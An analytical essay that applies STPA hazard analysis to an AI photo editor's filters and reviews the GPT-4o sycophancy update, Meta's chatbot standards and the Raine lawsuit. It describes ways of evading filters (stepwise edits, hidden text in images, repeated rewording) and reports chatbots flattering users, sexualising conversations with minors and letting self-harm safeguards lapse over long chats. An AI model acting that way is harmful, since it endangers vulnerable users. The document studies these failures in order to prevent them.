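The drawing shows the terms of service as an arrow from the company to the user, who receives this instruction at sign-up. The arrow belongs there because Leveson and Thomas count law, regulation and social rules as forms of control. They also warn that "a control structure does not assume obedience", so an arrow means only that someone can send an instruction.

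Falzone and Treynor Sloss quote the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby's four conditions for controlling a system: a goal, a way to change the system's state, a model of the system, and a way to observe its state. A company that relies on its terms alone has a goal and perhaps a rough idea of how people use the product, but it can't see what the user types or stop the edit. The request filter can check the user's words and block the request.

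### Four kinds of unsafe action

In the third stage, the analyst examines how each action in the control structure could lead to a hazard in any of four ways: the controller doesn't act, acts when it shouldn't or in the wrong way, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or continues too long. Each entry must name the controller, the action and the circumstances that make it dangerous, because refusing a request or letting one through is harmless in most circumstances. The analyst then turns each entry into a requirement, and the requirement into a test.

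| Kind | Unsafe action | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not done | The request filter does not refuse when a user asks for a sexualised picture of the person in the photograph [H1, H2] | The filter must refuse every such request, however the user words it | Testers use photographs of adult volunteers and a fixed list of requests, including slang, other languages and edits split into small steps, and count how many get through |
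| Done wrongly | The posting function publishes a picture that the output check has not released [H1, H2] | The posting function must publish only pictures with a recorded release | Engineers switch the output check off and confirm that the service publishes nothing |
| Done at the wrong time | The complaints desk hides a sexualised picture days after the person in it has reported it [H1, H2] | The desk must hide a reported picture within an hour, and decide afterwards whether to restore it | Testers report harmless marked pictures at night and during a simulated flood of complaints, and time the response |
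| Stopped too soon | The product owner lifts an emergency restriction while the feature still fails the test that led to it [H1, H2] | The restriction must stay until the feature passes that test | On a copy of the service, an engineer tries to lift the restriction without a passing result and confirms that the system prevents it |

The hour is an assumption that a real team would have to justify. Once a lawyer has checked the plan, testers could test for H2 without creating illegal images by disconnecting the image model and recording only whether the filter refuses.

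The table has one entry of each kind, but a full analysis would go through all four kinds for every action of every controller. Some entries will lead to none of the listed hazards. Suppose the complaints desk keeps an account closed for months after it has cleared the user. This action continues for too long and harms the user, but not through H1, H2 or H3. According to the handbook, such an entry may mean that the list lacks a hazard. The team would then consider adding one about people who lose a service without having broken a rule.

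### Working back to the causes

In the fourth stage, analysts work out how the unsafe actions in the table could happen. Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a controller acts unsafely, and all of them could apply to the request filter. The controller can break down, for instance if the filter crashes under heavy load and the service lets through every request the filter doesn't answer. Its rule can be flawed, as the block on Grok's account was when it missed leotards. Another controller can give it a bad instruction, for instance when the product owner relaxes the filter because too many customers have complained about refusals. It can also lack information. If a user undresses somebody in an image through five small edits and the filter keeps no record of earlier ones, each request looks innocent.

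A controller can also act correctly and have no effect. The filter may refuse a request in the app while the website sends the same request straight to the model. The analyst has to look for these cases separately because the filter itself is working correctly.

The handbook covers attackers by adding a question about how somebody could cause the same flaw on purpose, by faking, altering or blocking what a controller sends or receives. A user might hide text in the uploaded photograph to mislead the filter. A group might send the complaints desk so many false reports that a genuine one waits for days.

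Each cause leads to a more exact requirement than the one in the table. The service must refuse when the filter returns no answer. The filter must compare each result with the original upload as well as the previous edit. The website, the app and the public account must send every request through the same filter. An engineer can build and test each of these more easily than an instruction to prevent abuse.

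### What two checks let through

Leveson and Thomas require the analyst to keep an unsafe action on the list even when another safeguard could catch it, so the filter's misses stay there despite the later output check. The team will still want to know how much the output check helps, and it can make a first estimate with simple arithmetic. All the figures here are assumptions.

Suppose users make 1,000,000 requests a day, 1% of them are abusive, and every request that gets past the filter produces one picture. That makes 10,000 abusive requests a day. A filter that catches 95% of them lets 500 through. If the output check catches 90% of abusive pictures, and its errors are independent of the filter's, 50 a day get through, or about 18,000 a year.

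The condition about the mistakes matters a great deal. The number of abusive requests that get through is the total number, multiplied by the share the filter misses, multiplied by the share of those that the output check also misses. The output check's 10% miss rate is for abusive pictures in general, so it would miss 1,000 of all 10,000. If the 500 that slip past the filter are all among those 1,000, the output check stops none of them and 500 a day still get through, even though both advertised rates are correct. Without knowing how far the misses overlap, a reader can tell only that the daily number is between 0 and 500. To find out, the team has to run the output check on pictures that got past the filter and report that miss rate separately.

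Overlap is likely when one company builds both checks, because it may train them on the same labelled pictures with the same definition of a sexualised image. In *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety*, Thomas and Van Houdt (2024) say that accidents can have shared causes that defeat independence without any part failing. A hazard can also disable the safeguard against it, as happened in one of the two aircraft battery malfunctions in 2013 that the handbook describes. The manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system to draw smoke away from the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered it.

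If the filter also wrongly refuses 1% of the 990,000 innocent requests, that is 9,900 refusals a day, compared with 9,500 correct ones. More than half the people refused would have done nothing wrong. A product owner who reads their complaints has a strong reason to relax the filter, so the analysis should cover the decision whether to relax it.

### Methods that estimate probabilities

STPA produces requirements but doesn't estimate how often a hazard will occur, as probabilistic risk assessment does. Engineers used probabilistic risk assessment in the Apollo space programme and later in nuclear power, where they trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor core and estimate the probability of each. For a power network, an analyst can calculate the probability of a failure from the known failure rates of generators, transformers and breakers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment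 for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same calculation isn't possible for a neural network, because engineers can't separate it into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour also changes with further training and new releases, and it may fail in ways that the analysts have not included.

In their framework, the assessor therefore estimates likelihood and severity in bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of giving exact probabilities. The assessor looks for hazards by going through aspects of the system, including its capabilities, its specialist knowledge and what it can act upon, then traces how each one could lead to harm in society. The assessor also records the evidence and assumptions behind every estimate. A workbook combines the estimates into a report card for the decision-maker.

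For the photo editor, 50 abusive pictures a day and 500 a day fall in neighbouring bands. An assessor who has not measured the overlap between the two checks should report both bands on the report card, so that a decision-maker can see how much depends on the missing test. The company still has to set an acceptance criterion, because no estimate can determine how many such pictures are tolerable.

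Leveson and Thomas object to probabilities more fundamentally, because combining failure rates assumes that failures are random, and they hold that software and people do not behave that way. Mylius thinks expert judgement without numbers may suit frontier AI best, because data are sparse and some of the possible events have no precedent. Wisakanto and colleagues agree about the data but think that a documented band supports better reasoning. The disagreement matters more for a rare catastrophe than for a photo editor, where a few thousand test requests produce actual frequencies. The developer of a photo editor also has a practical need for numbers, because the EU's ban on nudification tools accepts safeguards that make the banned images sufficiently unlikely. It is hard to see how a company could show that without an estimate.

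### Cost, skill and gaps

The most common complaint about STPA is the amount of work it takes. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis in British airspace, lists 317 unsafe control actions. The analysts examined 110 of them further, found 377 causes and wrote 432 requirements, which they then had to cut to 124 priorities. An AI company that releases a feature every few weeks could reasonably object to that much work.

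Some analyses have been smaller, however. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time analysing the reliability of a service. Correcting the defects they found would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if they had done the analysis at the start. That estimate comes from people who favoured the method, and Thomas, who co-wrote the original account, helped develop STPA. Falzone and Treynor Sloss, writing later for Google, say that each analysis takes "engineer-weeks" and that their teams have found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes an analysis of a generative AI training programme that took about 50 hours over four months. The facilitators called the result accurate but not exhaustive.

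Mylius adds that a company can reuse much of one analysis for its next product and can start with the harm it fears most. He suggests a trial in which one or two people analyse a single threat model, compare the hazards they find with those the company had already identified, and record the cost. This seems a fair way to settle the argument, and it would cost very little compared with training a model.

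Skill may be a bigger obstacle than time. Google found that its engineers struggled to learn to draw a useful control structure in a two-day workshop. In *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, Thomas and Young (2026) audited an American government project that had applied STPA to an important information system for several years without the expected results. They scored it against SAE J3307, an engineering standard from March 2025 that sets out what a complete STPA requires, and 57 of the 70 items scored zero. They considered the team talented, but it had no formal training or experienced facilitator, and it had used the vocabulary of STPA without carrying out most of the steps. The auditors noted that the standard did not exist for much of the project. They also teach and consult on STPA, so they have an interest in recommending training, but their scores are still a useful warning that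 a company could publish a report full of "unsafe control actions" without having done the analysis. A reader should check whether each test traces back to a requirement, an unsafe action, a hazard and a loss.

Even a careful team can't prove that it has found everything. The handbook calls its four kinds of unsafe action "provably complete", but that covers only the ways a given action can be unsafe. If the team leaves a controller out of the drawing, as X left Grok out of its earlier risk reports, it will never examine that controller's actions. Leveson and Thomas, describing their own method, say that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and more. Thomas and Van Houdt describe a more independent test, although Thomas co-wrote that report too. Specialists from the American, European and Brazilian aviation authorities, NASA and the UN's aviation agency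 applied STPA to real systems that had already been through a standard safety assessment. The organisers did not show them the actual safety events until they had finished. The specialists found real flaws that the earlier teams had missed. The result supports using STPA in addition to other methods, but gives little evidence of what both might miss.

Adversaries cause a different problem, because they change their behaviour after the analysis is finished. The 95% catch rate came from a fixed list of requests, and users can try others. If a refused user rewords the request ten times, and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. The team can account for this by keeping the analysis up to date. Because every test leads back to a hazard, as Mylius points out, the team can see which parts to revise when circumstances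 change. Each reported way past the filter becomes a new cause in the fourth stage and a new item on the testers' list. The repeated attempts also expose missing feedback, since the filter in the drawing has no record of earlier refusals. The team could give it a count of refusals for each account, although a determined user would then open new accounts.

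## Two internal reviews: a GPT-4o update and Meta's chatbot rules

The photo-editor example assumed that somebody wanted the harmful picture, but a chatbot can also harm a user who asks for nothing forbidden. A review that looks mainly for abusers can miss this kind of harm, as OpenAI did in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The update made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

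OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It published its account of the review four days later. The account is the company's own, but it covers the checks, the doubts and the reason for launching in enough detail for a reader to follow the decision.

### How the update came to flatter people

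OpenAI adjusts a model's behaviour by giving it prompts, rating its answers with several "reward signals", and changing the model so that highly rated answers become more likely. The signals measure things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. When the signals conflict, their relative weights determine which kind of answer is rated higher.

The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had tested the changes individually, and each looked like an improvement. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. No single part had failed, as in the accidents that STPA was designed to find.

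### What the review checked

OpenAI's account describes four kinds of check on an update like this one.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations (fixed sets of test prompts) | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing (experienced staff talk to the model) | Whether it seems helpful and respectful in practice | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some testers disliked the change in tone, and some said the model "felt" slightly off |
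| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by a malicious user, plus answers to questions about suicide and health | OpenAI reports no failure |
| A/B test (a small number of users get the new version) | Ratings, side-by-side preferences, patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI also red-teams its most advanced models and tests them for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack. It is unclear from OpenAI's account whether this update went through either process, but a test for help with cyberattacks would not have detected flattery.

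None of OpenAI's checks before release measured sycophancy, so no test result could have stopped the launch because of it. The company had already identified the hazard. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. Researchers at the company were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the release process.

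The reviewers had to weigh good scores and satisfied users against a few testers' impression that something was off. They launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call". They had no rule for this situation. If they had decided beforehand to hold a release until somebody had investigated any unexplained doubt from an experienced tester, the testers would not have had to make a case against the good results.

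OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's judgement. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and give hands-on testing more weight. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference. It promised to announce even subtle changes in future, along with their known limitations.

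### Why averages and preferences hid the hazard

An average can conceal serious harm to a small group. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that about 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI has not published the sizes of its A/B tests, but suppose one gives the new model to 10,000 people and the old one to another 10,000, and half of each group is satisfied. About 15 people in each group would show signs of attachment. If the update turned all 15 from satisfied to dissatisfied, satisfaction would fall by 0.15 percentage points, which is too small to notice because chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.7 points between groups of this size. Among the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode,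 the same share would be 750,000 people.

A larger test would detect a fall that small only if the people at risk disliked the new model. Someone who is starting to believe that his colleagues are plotting against him may well prefer a chatbot that agrees. His thumbs-up then counts in the update's favour, and a larger test makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Preference tests can also miss the value of a safeguard. OpenAI later tested "safety summaries", part of its work on helping ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. This suggests that the summaries would not annoy users, but a preference test would give OpenAI no reason to add them.

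### The evidence from 11 models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., *Science*, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorse what a user has done or plans to do. The models included GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several that anyone can download. They received 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature. The forum had judged all the selected posters to be in the wrong. A language model, checked against human raters, decided whether each answer endorsed the action.

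On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the forum posts was zero by design and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. The models sided with 51% of the posters whom the forum had condemned and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The forum's voters may not represent everyone, but the researchers report that the result held when they compared the models with paid raters instead.

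They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel of their own with a flattering or a critical chatbot. Those given the flattering chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined quarrels. Across the experiments, participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back for similar advice. An A/B test like OpenAI's would therefore have favoured the flattering chatbot.

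Participants who knew that the advice came from an AI trusted it less, but it influenced their judgement of the quarrel just as much. This is another reason to rank information for the user below changes to the product, although the label only identified the source and did not warn of flattery. The experiments had no neutral condition, so they compare flattery only with criticism. They also measured intentions right after a single exchange, so they cannot show the effects of months of flattery.

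Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators could require audits of behaviour before launch, using measures like theirs. The value of these audits would depend heavily on the acceptance criterion. A rule that an update must be no more sycophantic than the version it replaces might well have caught the April release. It would also allow a new model that sides with half of the people who have behaved badly, if the old one did too. The table-saw regulators avoided this problem by basing their limit on injury severity, but nobody has an equally clear line between harmless encouragement and harmful flattery.

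### Harms that build up over a conversation

In its first statement, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A rating of one answer is weak evidence of how good the two-hundredth answer to the same person will be.

Small risks per reply add up over a long conversation. If each reply had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of encouraging a delusion, a tester who checked single replies would probably call the model safe, but a conversation of 300 replies would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one that did. The real figure could be higher because the replies are not independent. The model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so once it has agreed that the colleagues are plotting, that agreement becomes part of the input for its next reply.

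OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. It wrote that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. A test made up only of first messages would miss the later failure. Several people who have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT describe long conversations of this kind.

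OpenAI had evidence about heavy use before the April update. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, reports that the company's safety researchers worked with a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people. The findings, published in March 2025, showed that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may simply use it more. The researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the idea made no progress for months. Doubt about causation is a good reason to run a better study, but not to skip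 a simple precaution in the meantime.

A team could test for flattery in long conversations by writing a program that plays the user. The program might play a man who suspects his colleagues and grows more certain each time the chatbot agrees with him. The team would run hundreds of these conversations to 200 messages each and mark every reply that endorsed the suspicion. The acceptance criterion should apply to the late replies and the worst conversations, since an average over all replies would hide them. The simulated user may not behave like a real one, so somebody should compare its conversations with those of real people in distress.

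OpenAI now runs tests broadly like this. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and the GPT-5.6 card both include mental-health benchmarks in which simulated users try to provoke bad answers. An earlier test, from October 2025, used long conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because models were likely to fail them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models at the time were more than 95% reliable in these conversations.

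### What OpenAI has measured since

In October 2025 OpenAI also published figures on emotional reliance, which it defines by signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being. It reported four results:

- About 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened attachment.
- On a set of difficult conversations, an automated grader found that 97% of the new GPT-5 model's answers met OpenAI's definition of good behaviour, compared with 50% for the August version.
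- Clinicians who judged 507 answers to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.
- In real use, the rate of answers that fell short dropped by an estimated 80%.

The 97% looks better than the clinicians' result partly because the two figures compare the new model with different predecessors. It also depends on OpenAI's own definition, which the company used both to train and to grade the model, so a high score partly shows that the model learned the grading criteria. A 42% reduction still leaves more than half of the undesirable answers, though these came from conversations that OpenAI chose for their difficulty and are weak evidence about ordinary use. The clinicians agreed with each other 71 to 77% of the time, which limits how precise any score of this kind can be.

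Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT laboratory that had worked on the earlier study found the new model significantly better in simulated mental-health crises, but still weak in responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The laboratory was outside the product team but not fully independent, because it had collaborated with OpenAI before.

OpenAI made a more lasting change by adding emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, and its card for GPT-5.1 lists this among the checks made before deployment. OpenAI also published emotional reliance scores for its newer voice models, GPT-Live, which scored 0.91 and 0.89 out of 1 on artificial prompts designed to be difficult, compared with 0.72 for the older voice models. People outside the company can now compare two releases and see whether the score fell, which they could not do in April 2025.

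### What Meta's standards allowed

Meta's internal rules for its AI chatbots, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and told staff and contractors which answers to treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. Reuters obtained the document and reported on it in August 2025. The standards allowed a chatbot to hold romantic or sensual conversations with a child and to comment on how attractive the child was, according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which republished the Reuters report.

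The standards also barred chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. But 13 was the minimum age for using Meta's AI services, according to Common Sense Media (2025), an American non-profit that reviews media and technology for families. The limit that Reuters quoted therefore applied only to children too young to be allowed to use the services. It did not mention teenagers, though other pages of the standards may have covered them.

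Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. It gave examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers, which made it more specific than most usage policies, so vague wording does not explain the result. One of the sample answers the reviewers saw was addressed to an eight-year-old.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters sent its questions, the company removed the passages that allowed chatbots to flirt or engage in romantic roleplay with children. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said those passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policies, which prohibited content that sexualised children. He acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta did not change other passages that Reuters had raised, and it declined to share the revised document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted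 text.

If the passages were a mistake, every department that signed the document missed it. Meta's general policy did little to protect children while the standards for building the chatbots contradicted it. The Wall Street Journal had reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots engaged in sexual roleplay with users of all ages, so the effects were already showing up in the product.

### Warnings before the approval

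In 2023, before Meta released its chatbots, US Senator Ed Markey wrote to the company that AI chatbots without proper safeguards seriously threatened the privacy and safety of users, especially minors. After the Reuters report, he wrote again and urged Meta to keep minors away from its chatbots altogether.

Staff inside Meta objected too. Their emails became public in January 2026 through a lawsuit against the company by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, over child safety on Facebook and Instagram. *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), a Reuters report republished by DZRH News, describes the emails. In January 2024, around the time the chatbots were released, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that letting adults create romantic companions who were under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. The head of global safety agreed, because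 it "sexualizes minors". Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that teenagers might use the companions mainly for sexual conversations.

The state alleges that the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, drove the decision to reject his safety staff's recommendations. Two employees wrote in March 2024 that he had rejected parental controls for the chatbots, and according to a summary of a February meeting, he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". But the filing includes nothing that Zuckerberg wrote himself. According to another message, he wanted to block explicit conversations with at least the younger teenagers and to stop adults from using under-18 characters for romance. Meta cited this in its defence and accused the state of picking documents selectively. The emails show fairly clearly that senior staff identified the hazard to children before Reuters did, but they are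 weaker evidence of who overruled whom, and on which point.

The Decoder reported that Meta later changed its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers and conversations about self-harm. On 28 August 2025 Common Sense Media published tests in which Meta AI encouraged discussion of self-harm and other dangerous activities and ignored requests for support. Common Sense Media advised that nobody under 18 use Meta AI. In January 2026 Meta stopped teenagers from using its AI characters until it had built a new version.

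### Red-teaming results in court

The New Mexico trial also revealed test results that Meta had not published. Damon McCoy, a New York University professor and expert witness for the state, cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots violated the company's content policies up to 67% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*. The tests concerned an unreleased product, according to the headline of Axios' *Unreleased Meta product didn't protect kids from exploitation, tests found* (2026), although the NYU title suggests that children were already using the chatbots. Meta replied that it had not launched the product because its red-teaming had raised concerns, which is how such tests are meant to be used.

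If that is accurate, it is a good reply. A developer that finds a hazard before launch and holds the product back has used hazard analysis as intended, and a high failure rate in a serious red-teaming exercise can reflect the testers' effort. The 67% is also the highest figure, and the testers were trying to make the chatbot fail, so it does not mean two in three ordinary conversations went wrong.

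Meta did not publish the tests, so outsiders learned of them only because a state sued. The number doesn't show whether the chatbots Meta had released would have done better on the same prompts. It also counts violations of Meta's policies, so it depends on what those policies prohibited when the testers graded the answers. A chatbot that flirted with a child would have failed under the policy Stone described but passed under the standards Reuters obtained.

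On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about their sexual exploitation on its platforms, with a penalty of $375 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children’s mental health and safety* (2026). The verdict concerned Meta's social media services. NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *EVIDENCE FROM CCS RESEARCH CENTER IMPACTS LANDMARK RULING* (2026) describes an undercover operation in which abusers contacted a fake profile of a 13-year-old girl, but does not mention chatbots. The case is therefore useful here for the documents it made public, but the verdict is weak evidence of whether Meta's review of its chatbots was adequate.

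### Why the remedies differ

OpenAI's reviewers approved a GPT-4o update without checking it for sycophancy, while Meta's reviewers approved a chatbot rule whose text described the hazard. More testing can fix the fault in OpenAI's review. Measuring sycophancy before launch would probably have revealed the problem and given the uneasy testers a number to support their concerns.

The fault in Meta's standards was the acceptance criterion, so more testing would only have produced more passing answers. Contractors who graded a chatbot's answers against the standards would have marked a romantic reply to a child as acceptable. The people best placed to object had already lost the argument, so somebody with no stake in the launch had to read the criterion. Reuters did, and Meta deleted the passages within the same month.

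## The ChatGPT lawsuits: how a court would judge the analysis

New Mexico's verdict against Meta concerned social media, but the families suing over ChatGPT are asking courts to judge a chatbot. To decide whether ChatGPT was defective, a jury would have to examine much of what a hazard analysis contains, including the dangers OpenAI could foresee, the tests it ran and the safer designs it could have chosen. No jury has done so yet, and the claims about OpenAI's testing are still allegations.

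### The Raine family's claims about testing

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. He died by suicide on 11 April 2025. On 26 August his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They allege that ChatGPT validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and drew him away from his family.

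The *First Amended Complaint*, from the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o up to 13 May 2024, the day before Google was due to present a new model, and that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. It also alleges that he personally overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The one-week figure comes from press reports. The complaint quotes an employee who said that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the launch was safe, and it says that the team responsible for evaluating catastrophic risks later called the process "squeezed". OpenAI contests the suit, and no court has examined these claims.

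A week is enough time to run thousands of automated conversations, so the choice of tests matters more than the number of days. The family's evidence on this point is OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025. It reports that GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single request, but 73.5% when the test was a conversation of several turns. The lawyers infer that OpenAI had checked GPT-4o almost entirely with single requests. That is plausible, but the longer tests may also have been harder in other ways, and a document from 2025 is indirect evidence of what staff did in 2024.

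OpenAI also had a chance to find the problem after launch, as well as in the week before. In the eleven months between the launch and Adam's death, it could have run longer tests, and it changed the model's rules on self-harm.

### Was a safer design available?

From July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. Five days before the launch of GPT-4o, the company replaced them with the first Model Spec, which instructed the model to let users in distress feel heard, give them crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care, but still required the model to avoid encouraging or enabling it.

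The Raines argue that OpenAI could have kept the refusal, or ended the conversations, because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that no safeguard then ended a conversation or alerted his parents. If so, OpenAI had identified the hazard and could detect it, but detecting it did not trigger any measure that would protect him.

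But the old rule may not have been the better design. It covered content that promotes or depicts self-harm, and a boy describing his despair isn't clearly asking for that. A flat refusal can also leave someone in crisis with nobody to talk to. The complaint itself cites an open letter in which clinicians recommended that the chatbot say it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a helpline.

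Ending every conversation at the first flag would cut off many harmless ones. If the software wrongly flagged 2 in every 1,000 messages and ChatGPT handled a billion messages a day, there would be two million false alarms a day. Hundreds of flags on one account are much stronger evidence than a single flag, and OpenAI could have designed a control that responded to the total. A hazard analysis would have compared these options before the company changed the rule. The family's lawyers will presumably look for such a comparison in OpenAI's internal records.

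### OpenAI's answer and the terms of service

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. It called Adam's death a tragedy but said it was "not caused by ChatGPT", as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports. The company argued that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used the chatbot, and that the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

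Outsiders could not check this at the time, because OpenAI submitted the transcripts under seal. OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted selected parts of the chats that needed more context. In December, the company added that the family wanted to keep only some of the transcripts sealed and that OpenAI would follow the court's decision. Even if the count of 100 is right, it doesn't show that the design was safe, because OpenAI acknowledged in a post on the day the family sued that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

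OpenAI also claimed that Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm (Thubron, *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*). According to PC Gamer, the company pointed out in its filing that its terms bind users to its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". It also cited a clause in which users agree not to treat the output as their only source of truth. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

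The terms are a weak answer to the claim that the design was unsafe. Klyman's objection to holding people in crisis responsible under a usage policy applies here. The ban also undermines the claim that the use was "unforeseeable", since a company that bans a use by name and tests its model for it has evidently foreseen it. OpenAI's argument about causation is more serious, because the family has to show that the chatbot contributed to the death of a boy who was already at risk.

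OpenAI has not admitted that weakened safeguards played any part in Adam's death. Its admission about the flattering GPT-4o update doesn't help the family directly, because that update came out two weeks after he died.

### The tests a jury would apply

The Raines rely on strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it took care, and on negligence, which concerns the company's conduct. The table gives California's tests as the family's lawyers describe them.

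| Test | Question for the jury | What the Raines allege |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect: consumer expectations | Was the product less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use? | Consumers don't expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then encourage his suicide, or its safeguards to weaken in normal use |
| Design defect: risks and benefits | Do the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits? | The danger to teenagers was severe, and OpenAI could have used hard refusals |
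| Failure to warn | Did the company fail to warn of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about from the science of the time? | Parents received no adequate warning about emotional dependency or the limits of the safeguards |
| Negligence | Did the company fail to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm? | OpenAI cut safety testing short and overruled its safety staff |

Either design test is enough to establish a fault, but the family must also prove that the fault was a substantial factor in the death.

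The claim about one week of testing fits negligence best, because whether a product is defective doesn't depend on how much its maker tested it. Under strict liability, the testing is mainly evidence of what OpenAI knew or could have found out. That also matters for the duty to warn, where the date of OpenAI's knowledge is important. In its August 2025 post, the company wrote that it had learned "over time" that safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, but it didn't say when.

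The risk-benefit test comes closest to a hazard analysis. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court let juries consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost. The court also held that once the injured person shows that the design contributed to the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A developer that never compared its design with an alternative would have little evidence to show the jury.

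Law360's *How Calif. Ruling Defines Drug Cos.' R&D Responsibilities* reports that the California Supreme Court recently held that drugmakers have no duty to bring an allegedly safer alternative to market more quickly. OpenAI might argue by analogy that it had no duty to release a safer model sooner. The Raines could reply that their case is different because they allege that OpenAI already had a safer rule and removed it.

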